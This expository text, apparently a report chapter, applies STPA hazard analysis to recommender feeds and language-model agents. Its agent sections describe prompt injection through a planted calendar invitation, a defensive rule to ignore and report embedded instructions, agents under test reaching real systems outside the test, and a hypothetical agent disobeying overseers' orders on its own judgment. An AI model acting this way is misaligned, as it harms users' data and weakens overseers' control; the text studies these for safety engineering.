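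These losses build up slowly and no single session causes a visible accident, so Tran treats each impulsive session as a small accident. The one hazard is that users open TikTok without thinking when they are bored or tired or have free time.

In the control structure, TikTok's development team controls the recommender and the application, which together determine what appears on the screen. They act on the user's habits and attention, which are the controlled processes. Users are also controllers, but Tran calls them passive because they can choose only from the options the team has designed.

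| Controller listed | Unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 10 | It lets users dismiss a screen-time alarm and carry on |
| Recommender | 3 | It keeps showing videos the user likes after the session has already gone on too long |
| User | 2 | The application doesn't introduce screen-time settings to users who are unaware of them |
| Development team | 2 | It relies on engagement figures when it decides which features to build |

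Only three of the 17 entries concern the recommender. Much of the danger Tran identifies comes from ordinary software, such as notifications and "streaks" that reward friends for messaging each other every day.

The two entries listed under the user describe something the application fails to offer. No entry has the user as its source, although the diagram shows the user as a controller. Such an entry could read, "The user dismisses the sleep reminder at midnight with an exam the next morning." Tran also found no entries for actions that come too early or too late, but a first reminder after two hours of scrolling would be too late.

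A more serious gap is in the fourth step, where Tran sets aside feedback as a source of loss scenarios, reasoning that it mainly concerns malfunctions and that TikTok's features work as intended. But the *Handbook* also treats feedback that the designers never provided as a cause. Viewing time shows that someone kept watching but not whether they were glad they did. An analyst who included this cause could require TikTok to ask users regularly whether a session was worth their time and to use the answers in ranking.

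Tran had no access to TikTok's internal workings and reconstructed its teams from job advertisements and published sources. The interviews give a good idea of how these students use the app, but 12 people are too few to show how common the losses are.

### How preferences can shift with exposure

De Pasquale and colleagues give a simple model of one user and one topic. The user's opinion at step t is x(t), between 0 and 1, and the ranker shows an item with a stance r(t), also between 0 and 1. The opinion then moves part of the way towards the item:

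x(t+1) = (1 − α)x(t) + αr(t)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each item affects the user. The ranker shows the item closest to the user's opinion x, so r = 1 if x is above 0.5 and r = 0 otherwise.

Suppose α is 0.1 and two users start close together, at 0.55 and 0.45. The first user's opinion after one item is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.595.

| Items shown | First user | Second user | Gap |
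|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 0.365 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.328 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.157 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.945 | 0.055 | 0.89 |

The ranker has no goal of making anyone extreme. It matches each user's current opinion, and the loop does the rest.

However, the result follows almost directly from the assumption that people move towards whatever they see. The value of α is also invented. At 0.1, a user covers half the remaining distance to the extreme in about seven items, but at 0.001 it takes almost 700.

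One remedy is to show some items at random. If one item in five has a random stance, the average stance shown to a user above 0.5 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A user who stays above 0.5 then settles around 0.9 instead of 1, a modest improvement. In simulations by De Pasquale and colleagues, more randomness reduced polarisation but also reduced engagement. They suggest a ranker could do better by choosing items that offer a new viewpoint and still suit the user's other interests.

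De Pasquale and colleagues measure engagement as x × r, which fits only half of the model. For a user at x = 0.3, the matching item (r = 0) gives no engagement, while the opposite one (r = 1) gives 0.3. A ranker that maximised this measure would show r = 1 to everyone, and all users would drift to the same extreme. The hazard would be uniformity rather than polarisation, so the model's prediction depends heavily on what the ranker maximises. They also acknowledge that people sometimes engage with things that offend them.

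The ranker has a smaller role in the model in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). A user's interest in an item, μ, rises by a small step δ if they click on it and falls by δ if they see it and don't click. The probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ). If μ is 1 and δ is 0.01, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average. If μ is −1, it falls by the same amount. Interest therefore tends to move to an extreme even if the system picks items at random, and the ranker can only slow this down or speed it up. In the simulations, interest moved to extremes faster with rankers that knew the user's interests perfectly than with one that chose at random, so better prediction made the problem worse.

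*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people also tire quickly of very similar items, which would pull interest back towards the middle. The rule of Jiang and colleagues can represent this boredom with a negative δ, so that a click lowers interest. Their simulation includes items with a negative δ. They state that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but by their own rule, interest in these items should stay near zero.

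### Five ways to draw the same feed

Suppose a user of a video app has begun to skip meals, and the feed fills with extreme diet videos. An analyst could draw the control structure in at least five ways, each with its own unsafe control action.

| Controller | Controlled process | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker | User | The ranker shows extreme diet videos to a user who is skipping meals |
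| User | Feed | The user watches diet videos to the end while trying to get rid of them |
| User, with the ranker as information source | The user's own eating | The user skips another meal when already underweight |
| Platform staff | Ranker | Staff give viewing time more weight before testing the effect on vulnerable users |
| Platform, through the ranker | Public discourse | The platform promotes extreme diet videos while creators are copying whatever spreads |

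An analyst who treats the ranker as the controller has to consider when it should stop showing something. That decision requires information that viewing time doesn't provide, because a worried user may watch for as long as an entertained one.

In the second drawing, the user steers the feed by clicking. Leqi and Dean mention this alternative and associate it with user experience and recourse. It shows that users need feedback too. Someone who watches a diet video out of alarm may not know that watching it leads the ranker to show more like it, and a "not interested" button may have little effect. But this drawing can assign users responsibility for a mechanism they didn't design and can't inspect.

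An analyst who draws the ranker as an information source will ask whether the videos are accurate and what they leave out, as with advice to a professional. This approach suits a service where someone searches for a film and picks one from a list. It works less well for an app that plays the next video automatically, because the user accepts the ranker's choice by doing nothing.

The fourth drawing is a development loop, in which staff control the ranker through the metrics they reward. Facebook's 2018 change belongs here, and Tran traces some of the 17 unsafe control actions to the development team's reliance on engagement figures. Average figures are poor feedback about small groups, because total viewing time can rise while a few thousand people get worse. But a diagram that stops at the staff doesn't show which videos harm which users.

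In the last drawing, the controlled process is a whole population. This view can reveal hazards even when no individual's opinion changes, as in another example from De Pasquale and colleagues. A platform has 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, it handles everyone at once and finds something to recommend to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. The others leave, and new users replace them in proportion to the current mix. The first group's expected share falls from 49.5% to 47% after one round and to about 26% after ten. A diagram of one user and one ranker would show that some people left, but not that the mix of users had changed.

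Creators also adapt. Leqi and Dean report that BuzzFeed's chief executive complained of pressure to make bad content after Facebook's change. Users influence one another too, so *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) and *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) treat the whole network as the controlled process. In the 2026 paper, the ranker has a separate input for each user and topic, while neighbours pull one another towards agreement. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that diverse feeds may achieve little if users talk mainly to like-minded people, which an analyst could easily miss by studying users one at a time.

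### Experiments on real feeds

The models are based on the assumption that feeds change people, and field experiments can test how much they do. Many of these experiments measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other, often on a scale from 0 to 100.

During the 2020 US election, researchers ran several experiments with Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Researchers also detected no such effect in experiments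 that limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that ranking hardly matters for political views. The study randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before, so the experiment could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

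Switching it on moved an index of policy and news attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That shift would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off had no detectable effect, and neither change altered affective polarisation.

A likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. The simple preference model can't reproduce this. If the first user in the example, whose opinion had reached 0.945, saw only balanced items (r = 0.5) for the next 20 steps, their opinion would fall back to 0.55. A more realistic model would need a second state, the list of accounts the user follows, which stays in place when the ranking changes. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways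 the survey did not record, and compliance was mostly self-reported.

Other researchers have designed their own rankings. In a 2025 experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, a browser extension moved politically hostile posts down the feed for ten days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap in warmth between the parties shrank by 2.1 points.

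Stray and colleagues extended this method to 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned each participant to the normal feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and another added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

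| Change to the feed | Time or engagement | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological instead of algorithmic, Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | Substantially less time | No detectable effect |
| Algorithm switched on, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no effect on affective polarisation |
| Algorithm switched off, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | Engagement down 0.06, not statistically significant | No detectable effect |
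| Five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Affective polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations |

The polarisation result in the last row is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten primary outcomes. Even if the rankings had no effect on ten independent outcomes, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such result. The finding is more credible because all five rankings had estimated effects in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect. It may underestimate what a platform could achieve, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change how creators or other users behaved.

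### Influence and control

A feed influences its users if a different feed would leave them with different beliefs or habits. Control also requires a goal and feedback about whatever the controller is trying to change, so an icy road influences a car but doesn't control it.

By this standard, rankers control what appears in the feed and are meant to control attention. They receive viewing time as feedback and adjust the feed to increase it. The experiments mostly support this, because people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm and engaged more with X when its algorithm was switched on. But this control is imperfect, since people in the trial by Stray and colleagues spent slightly more time on X when the researchers changed its ranking.

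The case that recommender systems control users' political attitudes is much weaker. The experiments show some influence, but not that any platform's ranker measured users' attitudes or steered them towards a target. Gauthier and colleagues do caution that their results may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Even the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, which researchers designed mainly to reduce polarisation, were not full controllers of attitudes, because they scored posts and did not adjust to participants' survey answers.

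A ranker that plans ahead would come closer to controlling preferences. In an invented example, a user clicks on 60% of cooking videos and 50% of videos about celebrity quarrels, but each quarrel video they see raises the second figure by five points, up to 90%. A ranker that maximises the next click always shows cooking and gets an average of six clicks from ten videos. A ranker that plans for all ten, and predicts how the user's taste will change, shows quarrels from the start and averages 7.2 clicks, despite getting fewer at first.

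*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* studies this kind of planning, with a ranker that accounts for future changes of opinion. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, reinforcement learning for recommenders is promising but still largely experimental. An analyst should therefore find out whether a ranker optimises the next response or a long series of responses. If it plans ahead, the analyst could require it to ignore any gain from changing the user's preferences.

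STPA doesn't require a controller to intend the harm it causes. A ranker optimized only for viewing time can still contribute to a hazard through its effects on beliefs, sleep or eating. The analyst can model it as a controller of attention and include those effects among the hazards, without claiming that it controls what people think.

Small average effects don't rule out such hazards. An average shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 1.2 and the others not at all. The political experiments also provide little evidence about users with eating disorders, whom a worst-case analysis has to include.

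Leqi and Dean anticipate the objection that treating people as a controlled process denies that they make choices, and say that they are not endorsing "mind control". But a diagram in which users only react gives the analyst no reason to ask what users want or how they could get it. If the diagram also shows users as controllers of the feed, the analyst can require the ranker to show fewer diet videos when someone asks for fewer, and the app to confirm the change.

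## Language-model agents with tools and human principals

A language-model *agent* can do much more than a feed, which acts on its users mainly by choosing what to show them. The agent's developers connect it to tools such as a calendar, a mail server or a program that runs code. Given a task, the model chooses a tool, gets the result back as text, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. The agent's *principals* are the people and organisations it works for, usually including the developer who trained the model, the operator who built a product with it, and the user who sets the task.

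An agent therefore controls its tools while its principals control it. Cruise-control software has the same position between the driver and the car, but the driver's button and the radar are separate inputs, so the software can't mistake a distance reading for a new speed setting. An agent, by contrast, receives both instructions and tool results as text in its *context*, which is everything the model reads before its next step. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, point out that the output of one tool can influence all the reasoning that follows.

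### The arrows around a calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues use the example of an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user enters a medical appointment at noon, at the same time as a meeting with a colleague called Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then notifies colleagues in an email that reveals sensitive details of the appointment.

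A control structure for this agent could contain the following arrows. The operator and the log are additions to the published example.

| Message | From and to | Kind of arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and a choice of tools | Operator to agent | Control action |
| "Keep my calendar free of conflicts" | User to agent | Control action |
| Request to list events | Agent to calendar | Control action |
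| List of events | Calendar to agent | Feedback |
| "Move the meeting to 3 pm?" | Agent to user | Feedback |
| "Yes" | User to agent | Control action (approval) |
| Change to the meeting | Agent to calendar | Control action |
| Email about the change | Agent to mail server | Control action |
| Confirmation or error message | Calendar or mail server to agent | Feedback |
| Log of tool calls | Agent's software to operator | Feedback |
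| Order to stop | Operator to agent | Control action |

The request to list events is worth checking against the four types of unsafe control action, even though it changes nothing in the calendar and an analyst could treat it as part of the feedback path. It brings private details into the context, and from there they can get into an email. The agent may, for instance, request a whole year of events when it needs only one day.

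For the email, the four types might give these entries:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not email Bob after moving the meeting |
| Given | The agent emails Bob and gives the medical appointment as the reason |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent emails Bob the new time before the calendar has accepted the change |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The agent emails two of the meeting's five participants and stops |

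A single email has no duration, so the last entry treats the emails to all participants as one action.

The analyst also needs to check the user's approval. In the published example, the user agreed to move the meeting, but the agent's question did not mention the email. An analyst who drew only the agent and its tools would probably require the agent to leave out private details. If the diagram also includes the approval, the analyst can require the agent to show the user the email before asking for consent.

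The context is the closest thing an agent has to a written process model. After an incident, an analyst can read what information the agent had when it sent the email, and so apply Thomas's distinction between controllers that act on wrong information and controllers that act unsafely on correct information. If the calendar wrongly listed Bob as a participant in the medical appointment, the feedback was wrong. If it listed only the user, the agent had correct information and still disclosed the appointment. However, the context shows only what the agent could have used. The experiments with driving models showed that information can be available to a model but have little effect on its output.

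### A permission layer as actuator or controller

In many products, an agent's tool calls go through a *permission layer*, software that checks each call before carrying it out. If the layer only compares the tool's name with a fixed list, it resembles an actuator, and an analyst can treat its faults as problems in the control path, where a proper command fails to arrive or a forbidden one gets through. If the layer also checks the call's data and the agent's earlier actions, it makes its own decisions and is better drawn as a controller above the agent.

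The layer that Doshi and colleagues propose is a controller in this sense. They start from what each stakeholder values, such as the user's privacy and the participants' need for timely news, and turn these values into losses. They then look for behaviour that could cause the losses and write requirements to prevent it. This version of STPA skips the control structure and the four types. The two resulting rules for the calendar agent are that each email must exclude data private to people other than the recipient, and that the agent must send each participant one email after every change to an event.

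The layer can apply rules in four ways:

- it blocks a call, for example an email that contains private data
- it requires a call, such as the emails after a change
- it allows a call without asking, such as the first email to each participant after a change
- it asks the user to confirm, for instance when an email might need to include private information

A plain actuator can't supply a command that its controller never gave. To ensure that the required emails are sent, the layer would have to send them itself or block the agent's other actions until the agent sends them. Both are control actions that can be unsafe.

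Treating the layer as a controller also reveals a conflict between two of the suggested rules. One strict option blocks all emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. Another rule requires the agent to notify participants once it has moved a meeting. Because the agent has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, it would be both required and forbidden to send the email, and Bob would arrive at noon, unaware of the change. Doshi and colleagues offer the strict rule as one option among several, and hiding unrelated events from the agent would avoid the problem. An analyst who asked when blocking an email is unsafe would find the conflict between the rules before anyone built the layer.

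To test their approach, Doshi and colleagues described the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language in which a program can search for sequences of events that break a rule. The search quickly found cases in which private data reached an outside email, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. They compared one design with and without rules, so the result does not show whether STPA found better rules than another method would have. The search covered only sequences up to a certain length and assumed that every piece of data had the right privacy label. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would check a real agent's calls.

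*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) also treats checks as controllers. It applies STPA to a tool in which language models draft hazard analyses. The controllers are the language model, a set of validators that check the draft, software that compares drafts from different models, an export gate and an engineer. The gate releases a report as a PDF or an email only if the validators find no errors or the engineer gives a written reason for overriding them.

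The resulting hazards include an unrecorded call to the model, an unnoticed change of model version, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that biases the analysis. The team derived eight governance rules from these and other hazards. Most of these eight concern records and versions. Another 21 rules cover the quality of the analysis.

The four types could reveal a gap in the gate. The gate always saves the report as a text file so that the engineer can correct it, and nothing prevents the engineer from emailing that file. The validators also check mainly form, for instance by rejecting vague words such as "adequate", so the gate could release a well-written report that misses a serious hazard.

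### A retrieved document as feedback or rival command

Suppose an invitation in the calendar contains an instruction to email the user's whole schedule to a stranger. The invitation is feedback under Leveson and Thomas's test, because its sender has no authority over the agent. But the agent may obey the instruction as if the user had written it. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to publish private data.

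An analyst could instead draw the sentence as a command from a rival controller. This makes the danger easy to see, but the four types of unsafe control action then give little help, because a stranger who sends no command or stops too soon creates no hazard. A constraint on the stranger would also be useless because the operator cannot enforce it.

It is usually better to keep the arrow as feedback and add a loss scenario in which the agent mistakes feedback for a command. Thomas's list of faulty beliefs does not lead directly to this scenario, because the agent may be right about every event in the calendar but wrong about who may give it instructions. The analyst should therefore include who has that authority in what the agent's process model has to cover.

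Tetteh and colleagues require the tool to treat outside text as data, ignore any instructions in it and report them to the engineer. If this rule exists only in the model's instructions, it works only as long as the model follows it. A permission layer outside the agent could stop the agent from sending the schedule, whatever the agent had read.

But some documents do carry authority. If a user writes "book my trip according to the attached travel policy", the agent should follow the policy's instructions. The user gives the policy authority for that booking only, much as a court rule could give authority to a risk score. An analyst should therefore record which principal authorised a document and for what purpose.

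### Oversight that comes too late

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses a coding agent at a generic AI company, based on public documents. Its control structure has the safety and security staff at the top, followed by a software engineer, the agent and the company's codebase. The agent is a controlled process for the people above it and a controller of the code. The analysis focuses on two of the six losses it identifies: the loss of confidential information and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure.

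The paper discusses one unsafe control action in detail, in which the safety staff shut down an instance of the agent only after it has produced harmful output. It gives two possible reasons for the late shutdown. The staff may recognise the problem but have to follow a slow decision procedure, in which case every component could be working as designed. Alternatively, the warning signal may be delayed, queued or lost.

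The delays add up. If an agent makes r changes a minute, and detection, decision and shutdown take a, b and c minutes, the number of changes it makes before it stops is

N = r(a + b + c)

The public documents mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. If the decision then takes 15 minutes and the shutdown 5, an agent that makes one change a minute will make 50 changes before it stops. Reducing the monitoring delay to 5 minutes would still allow 25 changes. The analyst should therefore set a limit on the total delay and require advance approval for any change that the company could not reverse.

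The log in the calendar example has the same problem. It counts as feedback in the diagram, but it helps the operator prevent harm only if someone reads it in time. According to the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring their own agents by reviewing each session after it has ended. An engineer may already have accepted the agent's code by then.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) places the AI inside the controlled process and makes people the controllers. Its hypothetical example is an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags possible bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of the agent's work, adjust the agent and can take it out of service. The hazard is that a bomb threat goes unidentified. An appendix sorts the loss scenarios by where in the control loop they arise.

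| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 5 | The overseers depend on the agent and keep using it despite its errors |
| Actuator | 1 | Testing and approval delay an update while suspects adopt new code words |
| Controlled process | 6 | The agent gives privacy priority over flagging threats |
| Sensor | 1 | The samples give the overseers too favourable a picture of the agent's work |

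This arrangement is good at revealing failures of oversight because it leads the analyst to ask whether the samples are representative, how long an update takes, and whether the agency could manage without the agent. The numbers mean little, though, because most scenarios involve more than one part, as Barrett and colleagues note. The sensor scenario, for example, also depends on the agent's behavior.

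All the unsafe control actions listed are actions of the human overseers, such as taking a poorly performing agent out of service too late. The list has no entry for the agent flagging a plot only after the attack. The intelligence officers who receive the flags are also part of the controlled process, so the analysis barely addresses whether they understand a flag or receive too many. Barrett and colleagues recognise that an AI can be both controller and controlled process, but they limit this study to a simple loop and leave out AI controllers.

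In one scenario, the overseers tell the agent to flag every message that contains a certain word. Disobeying is safer because compliance would swamp the officers with false alarms, so the agent does not comply. The overseers see only that it has ignored an order, and they may force it to obey. STPA allows for such cases, but a pilot who disregards air traffic control can explain the refusal by radio. An analyst could add a similar feedback arrow from the agent to its overseers and require the agent to report any order it has not followed, with the reason.

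### Causes inside the company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) models a whole AI company as the system. An agent helps the company's researchers by writing code and running experiments, and it could leak confidential work. The structure includes the user, the agent, the software that passes tasks to it, automated and human reviewers, and the team responsible for the safeguards. The agent receives tasks from higher in the structure and makes its own requests, such as requests for files.

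In one scenario, the responsible team detects a possible leak but delays shutting the agent down because an important project is unfinished. Mylius gives several causes: the security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers, the team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the decision-makers underestimate the damage from a leak. None of these would appear in a diagram of the agent and its tools. An analyst could recommend letting the security staff stop the agent without a manager's consent.

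The analysis also covers excessive caution. The team may keep the agent shut down long after investigating and fixing the problem, so the company loses research time, which is another of the listed losses.

Some entries name the wrong source. For example, one entry under the agent's requests for files is that the automated review responds too slowly. The delay is in the review, but an analyst who inverted the entry in the usual way would place the resulting constraint on the agent.

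Mylius compared the results with an earlier outline of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for the same situation. STPA made explicit several causes the outline had not addressed. But the outline was not meant to be complete, so this is weak evidence that STPA finds more than another careful method. Mylius says other systematic methods might reach similar results, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

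*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* looks for organisational gaps using STECA, a related method that checks early descriptions of a system for missing or unclear responsibilities. The paper compiles a description from published safety frameworks and other public sources, then applies STECA to it. It finds four control actions with no named controller, including pausing or restricting an agent and reporting incidents. It also finds a named authority that could expand an agent's deployment but none that could reduce it. These gaps are in public documents, and a company may well have assigned the responsibilities internally, but outsiders can't check whether anyone would act until the company discloses this.

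The paper also uses a third method, FRAM, to study how normal variations in people's work can combine into a hazard. Over several months, a company might grant exceptions to its permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and give the same reviewers more and more of the agent's code. Each change may be reasonable, but all of them weaken control. The agent also reads the existing codebase before writing more, so its earlier work gradually becomes the standard for later work. If it repeatedly makes the same mistake, the mistake may end up in the tests as expected behavior.

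STPA can represent this second pattern as feedback from the codebase to the agent. The four types of unsafe control action are less likely to lead an analyst to it, because they apply to individual commands and the change takes months. The *Handbook* does tell analysts to consider controllers that become inadequate over time, so a thorough fourth step might still find it. The paper argues that FRAM produces a different kind of finding, but the same team used all three methods in parallel and published only part of its STPA results in the main text. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a full STPA would have missed.

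### The five structures compared

| Analysis | Role of the model | What it mainly brings out | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | Controller of three tools, under outside rules | Misuse of tools | One design with and without the rules |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Controller that drafts a hazard analysis, alongside checks and an engineer | Missing records and unchecked reports | Stronger and weaker models; AI tools and hardware |
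| Barrett and colleagues | Part of the controlled process | Failed oversight | No other method |
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | Controller of code and controlled process for staff | Late oversight and unclear responsibilities | Three methods used by one team |
| Mylius | Controller and controlled process inside a company | Failed oversight and organisational causes | An outline safety case |

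The model's role explains only part of these differences, and who else the diagram includes matters at least as much. Both Doshi and colleagues and Mylius deal with confidential data leaving an organisation. Doshi and colleagues' calendar analysis includes a user, an agent and its tools, and leads to a rule about what an email may contain. Mylius's analysis includes managers and security staff, and shows that they may not stop a leak in time. A company would need both results, because a rule can prevent a foreseen leak and a shutdown can limit an unforeseen one.

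None of the five studies represented the same agent in two ways and compared the results. The comparison by Tetteh and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the hazards depend on the system. A program searched the analyses for wording that matched the eight governance rules. It found three of these rules in two weaker models' analyses of the tool, and none in their analyses of a braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. Two stronger models produced all eight for the tool.

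However, the models had the eight rules in their instructions, which told them to report the matching unsafe control actions. The score of eight therefore partly measures how well the stronger models followed instructions. The weaker pair's result is more informative. Given no rules, this pair produced an average of 4.7 of the eight in three runs, which suggests that many of the hazards do follow from the tool's design. But the program matched only words, and no safety engineers independently assessed the same analyses.

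### Agents under test

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents being tested had acted on real systems outside the tests. People who thought of the model as the thing being tested may have overlooked its role as a controller.

When a language-model agent is tested, any tool call that reaches a network is a control action on whatever is connected to that network. An analyst can easily miss this when drawing the test as part of the development loop, with the evaluators as controllers and the model as the controlled process. In that loop the evaluators set a task and get back a score, so the agent's tool calls look like feedback to be graded. If the diagram doesn't include the network, the analyst has no reason to write "the agent sends a command to a computer that does not belong to the test".

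The published analyses would not have filled this gap. Mylius leaves out activities before deployment and puts the internet outside the system. Barrett and colleagues restrict their analysis to the operating phase. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* covers agents that a company already uses internally, and defines losses from the company's point of view. Every loss in Mylius's list is also a loss to the AI company. Harm to an outside organisation would count only indirectly, for example if it led to a fine or damaged the company's reputation.

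The incidents do not show that a missing arrow caused them. The evaluators may have known that the agents could send commands and relied on a barrier to keep them inside the test. STPA would have kept the entry on the list despite the barrier. The next step would have been to ask how the barrier could fail, who would notice, and how quickly they could stop the test. As with the Tempe crash, these questions are easier to think of afterwards.

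The *Have Leash* team drew its network as a controller, even though the exercise was a test, because the network would be flying a real aircraft with people on board. An analyst could draw a test of an agent in the same way, with the evaluators above the agent and every system the agent might reach below it. The owners of those systems would then be stakeholders, and the evaluators would need a way to contact them.

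## How far the results depend on the analyst

Two careful analysts can get different results from the same system. They may draw different control structures, with a neural network as a sensor in one and as a controller in the other, or they may start from the same diagram but list different unsafe control actions. Both are matters of *reliability*, which is how far analysts agree with each other or with their own earlier work. Analysts can also agree and both be wrong, because they missed the same hazard or listed one that can't occur. This is a matter of *validity*, which is how far the findings match the truth. Nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to check the findings against, so researchers usually compare them with an expert's analysis.

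### How researchers measure agreement

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA and two other whole-system methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Participants did their analyses on two occasions. The researchers compared each person's first and second attempts, and also compared the results with a reference set of risks.

The comparison works like a medical test. A risk that appears on both the analyst's list and the reference list is a hit (H). A risk only on the analyst's list is a false alarm (F), and one only on the reference list is a miss (M). A possible risk that neither list includes is a correct rejection (C). In a companion paper, Hulme, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, combines the four counts in the Matthews correlation coefficient:

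MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, researchers collect 100 possible risks of a delivery robot. An expert considers 20 of them real. An analyst lists 25, of which 12 are also on the expert's list. That gives 12 hits, 13 false alarms, 8 misses and 67 correct rejections:

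MCC = (12 × 67 − 13 × 8) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75) = 700 / 1,732 ≈ 0.40

The analyst and the expert agree on 79 of the 100 risks, but most of these are ones that neither of them listed, which is why the agreement looks better than 0.40.

The coefficient also depends on choices the analyst did not make. If the researchers had collected 200 possible risks and the extra 100 were on neither list, it would rise to 0.48. With only 60, it would fall to 0.26. The expert may also have overlooked some risks. If five of the 13 false alarms are real risks, correcting the expert's list raises the coefficient to 0.57 without any change in the analyst's work.

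Hulme and colleagues found that STPA identified the most risks. But its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, as were those of the other two methods, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Reliability here means one person's consistency over time. Two people would probably agree less, because they also differ in experience, but the study did not test this.

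### Experiments with different analysts

The closest evidence on agreement between analysts comes from studies of STAMP-CAST, which applies STAMP to past accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 experts spend a total of 180 hours on analyses with STAMP-CAST or one of two other methods. STAMP-CAST users agreed with each other significantly more than users of the other methods did, but agreement was weak to moderate for all three. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme tested the same three methods against an expert analysis, found moderate validity and judged it unsatisfactory.

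These results may not carry over to STPA. STPA analysts have to imagine what could happen, which leaves more room for disagreement than explaining a known event, as CAST analysts do. However, the four types of unsafe control action give STPA analysts a common set of prompts.

In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme report a better result for STPA, which had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the highest Matthews coefficient of the four methods. However, only one analyst used each method, so the STPA analyst may have been better than the other three.

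Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis, divided into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train-door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. Each analysis ended with the group merging its members' findings into one list of software safety requirements.

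| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, but its total is everything the groups listed rather than an independent set of correct requirements. The unrounded averages add up to exactly 1, which can happen only if no two methods ever led to the same requirement or if the total counted repeated requirements more than once. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that the measure mostly reflects the length of each group's list.

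The STPA groups used almost all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time. The experiment did not test whether different groups would agree, because only one group applied each method to each system.

### The FAA evaluation and the engine shutdowns

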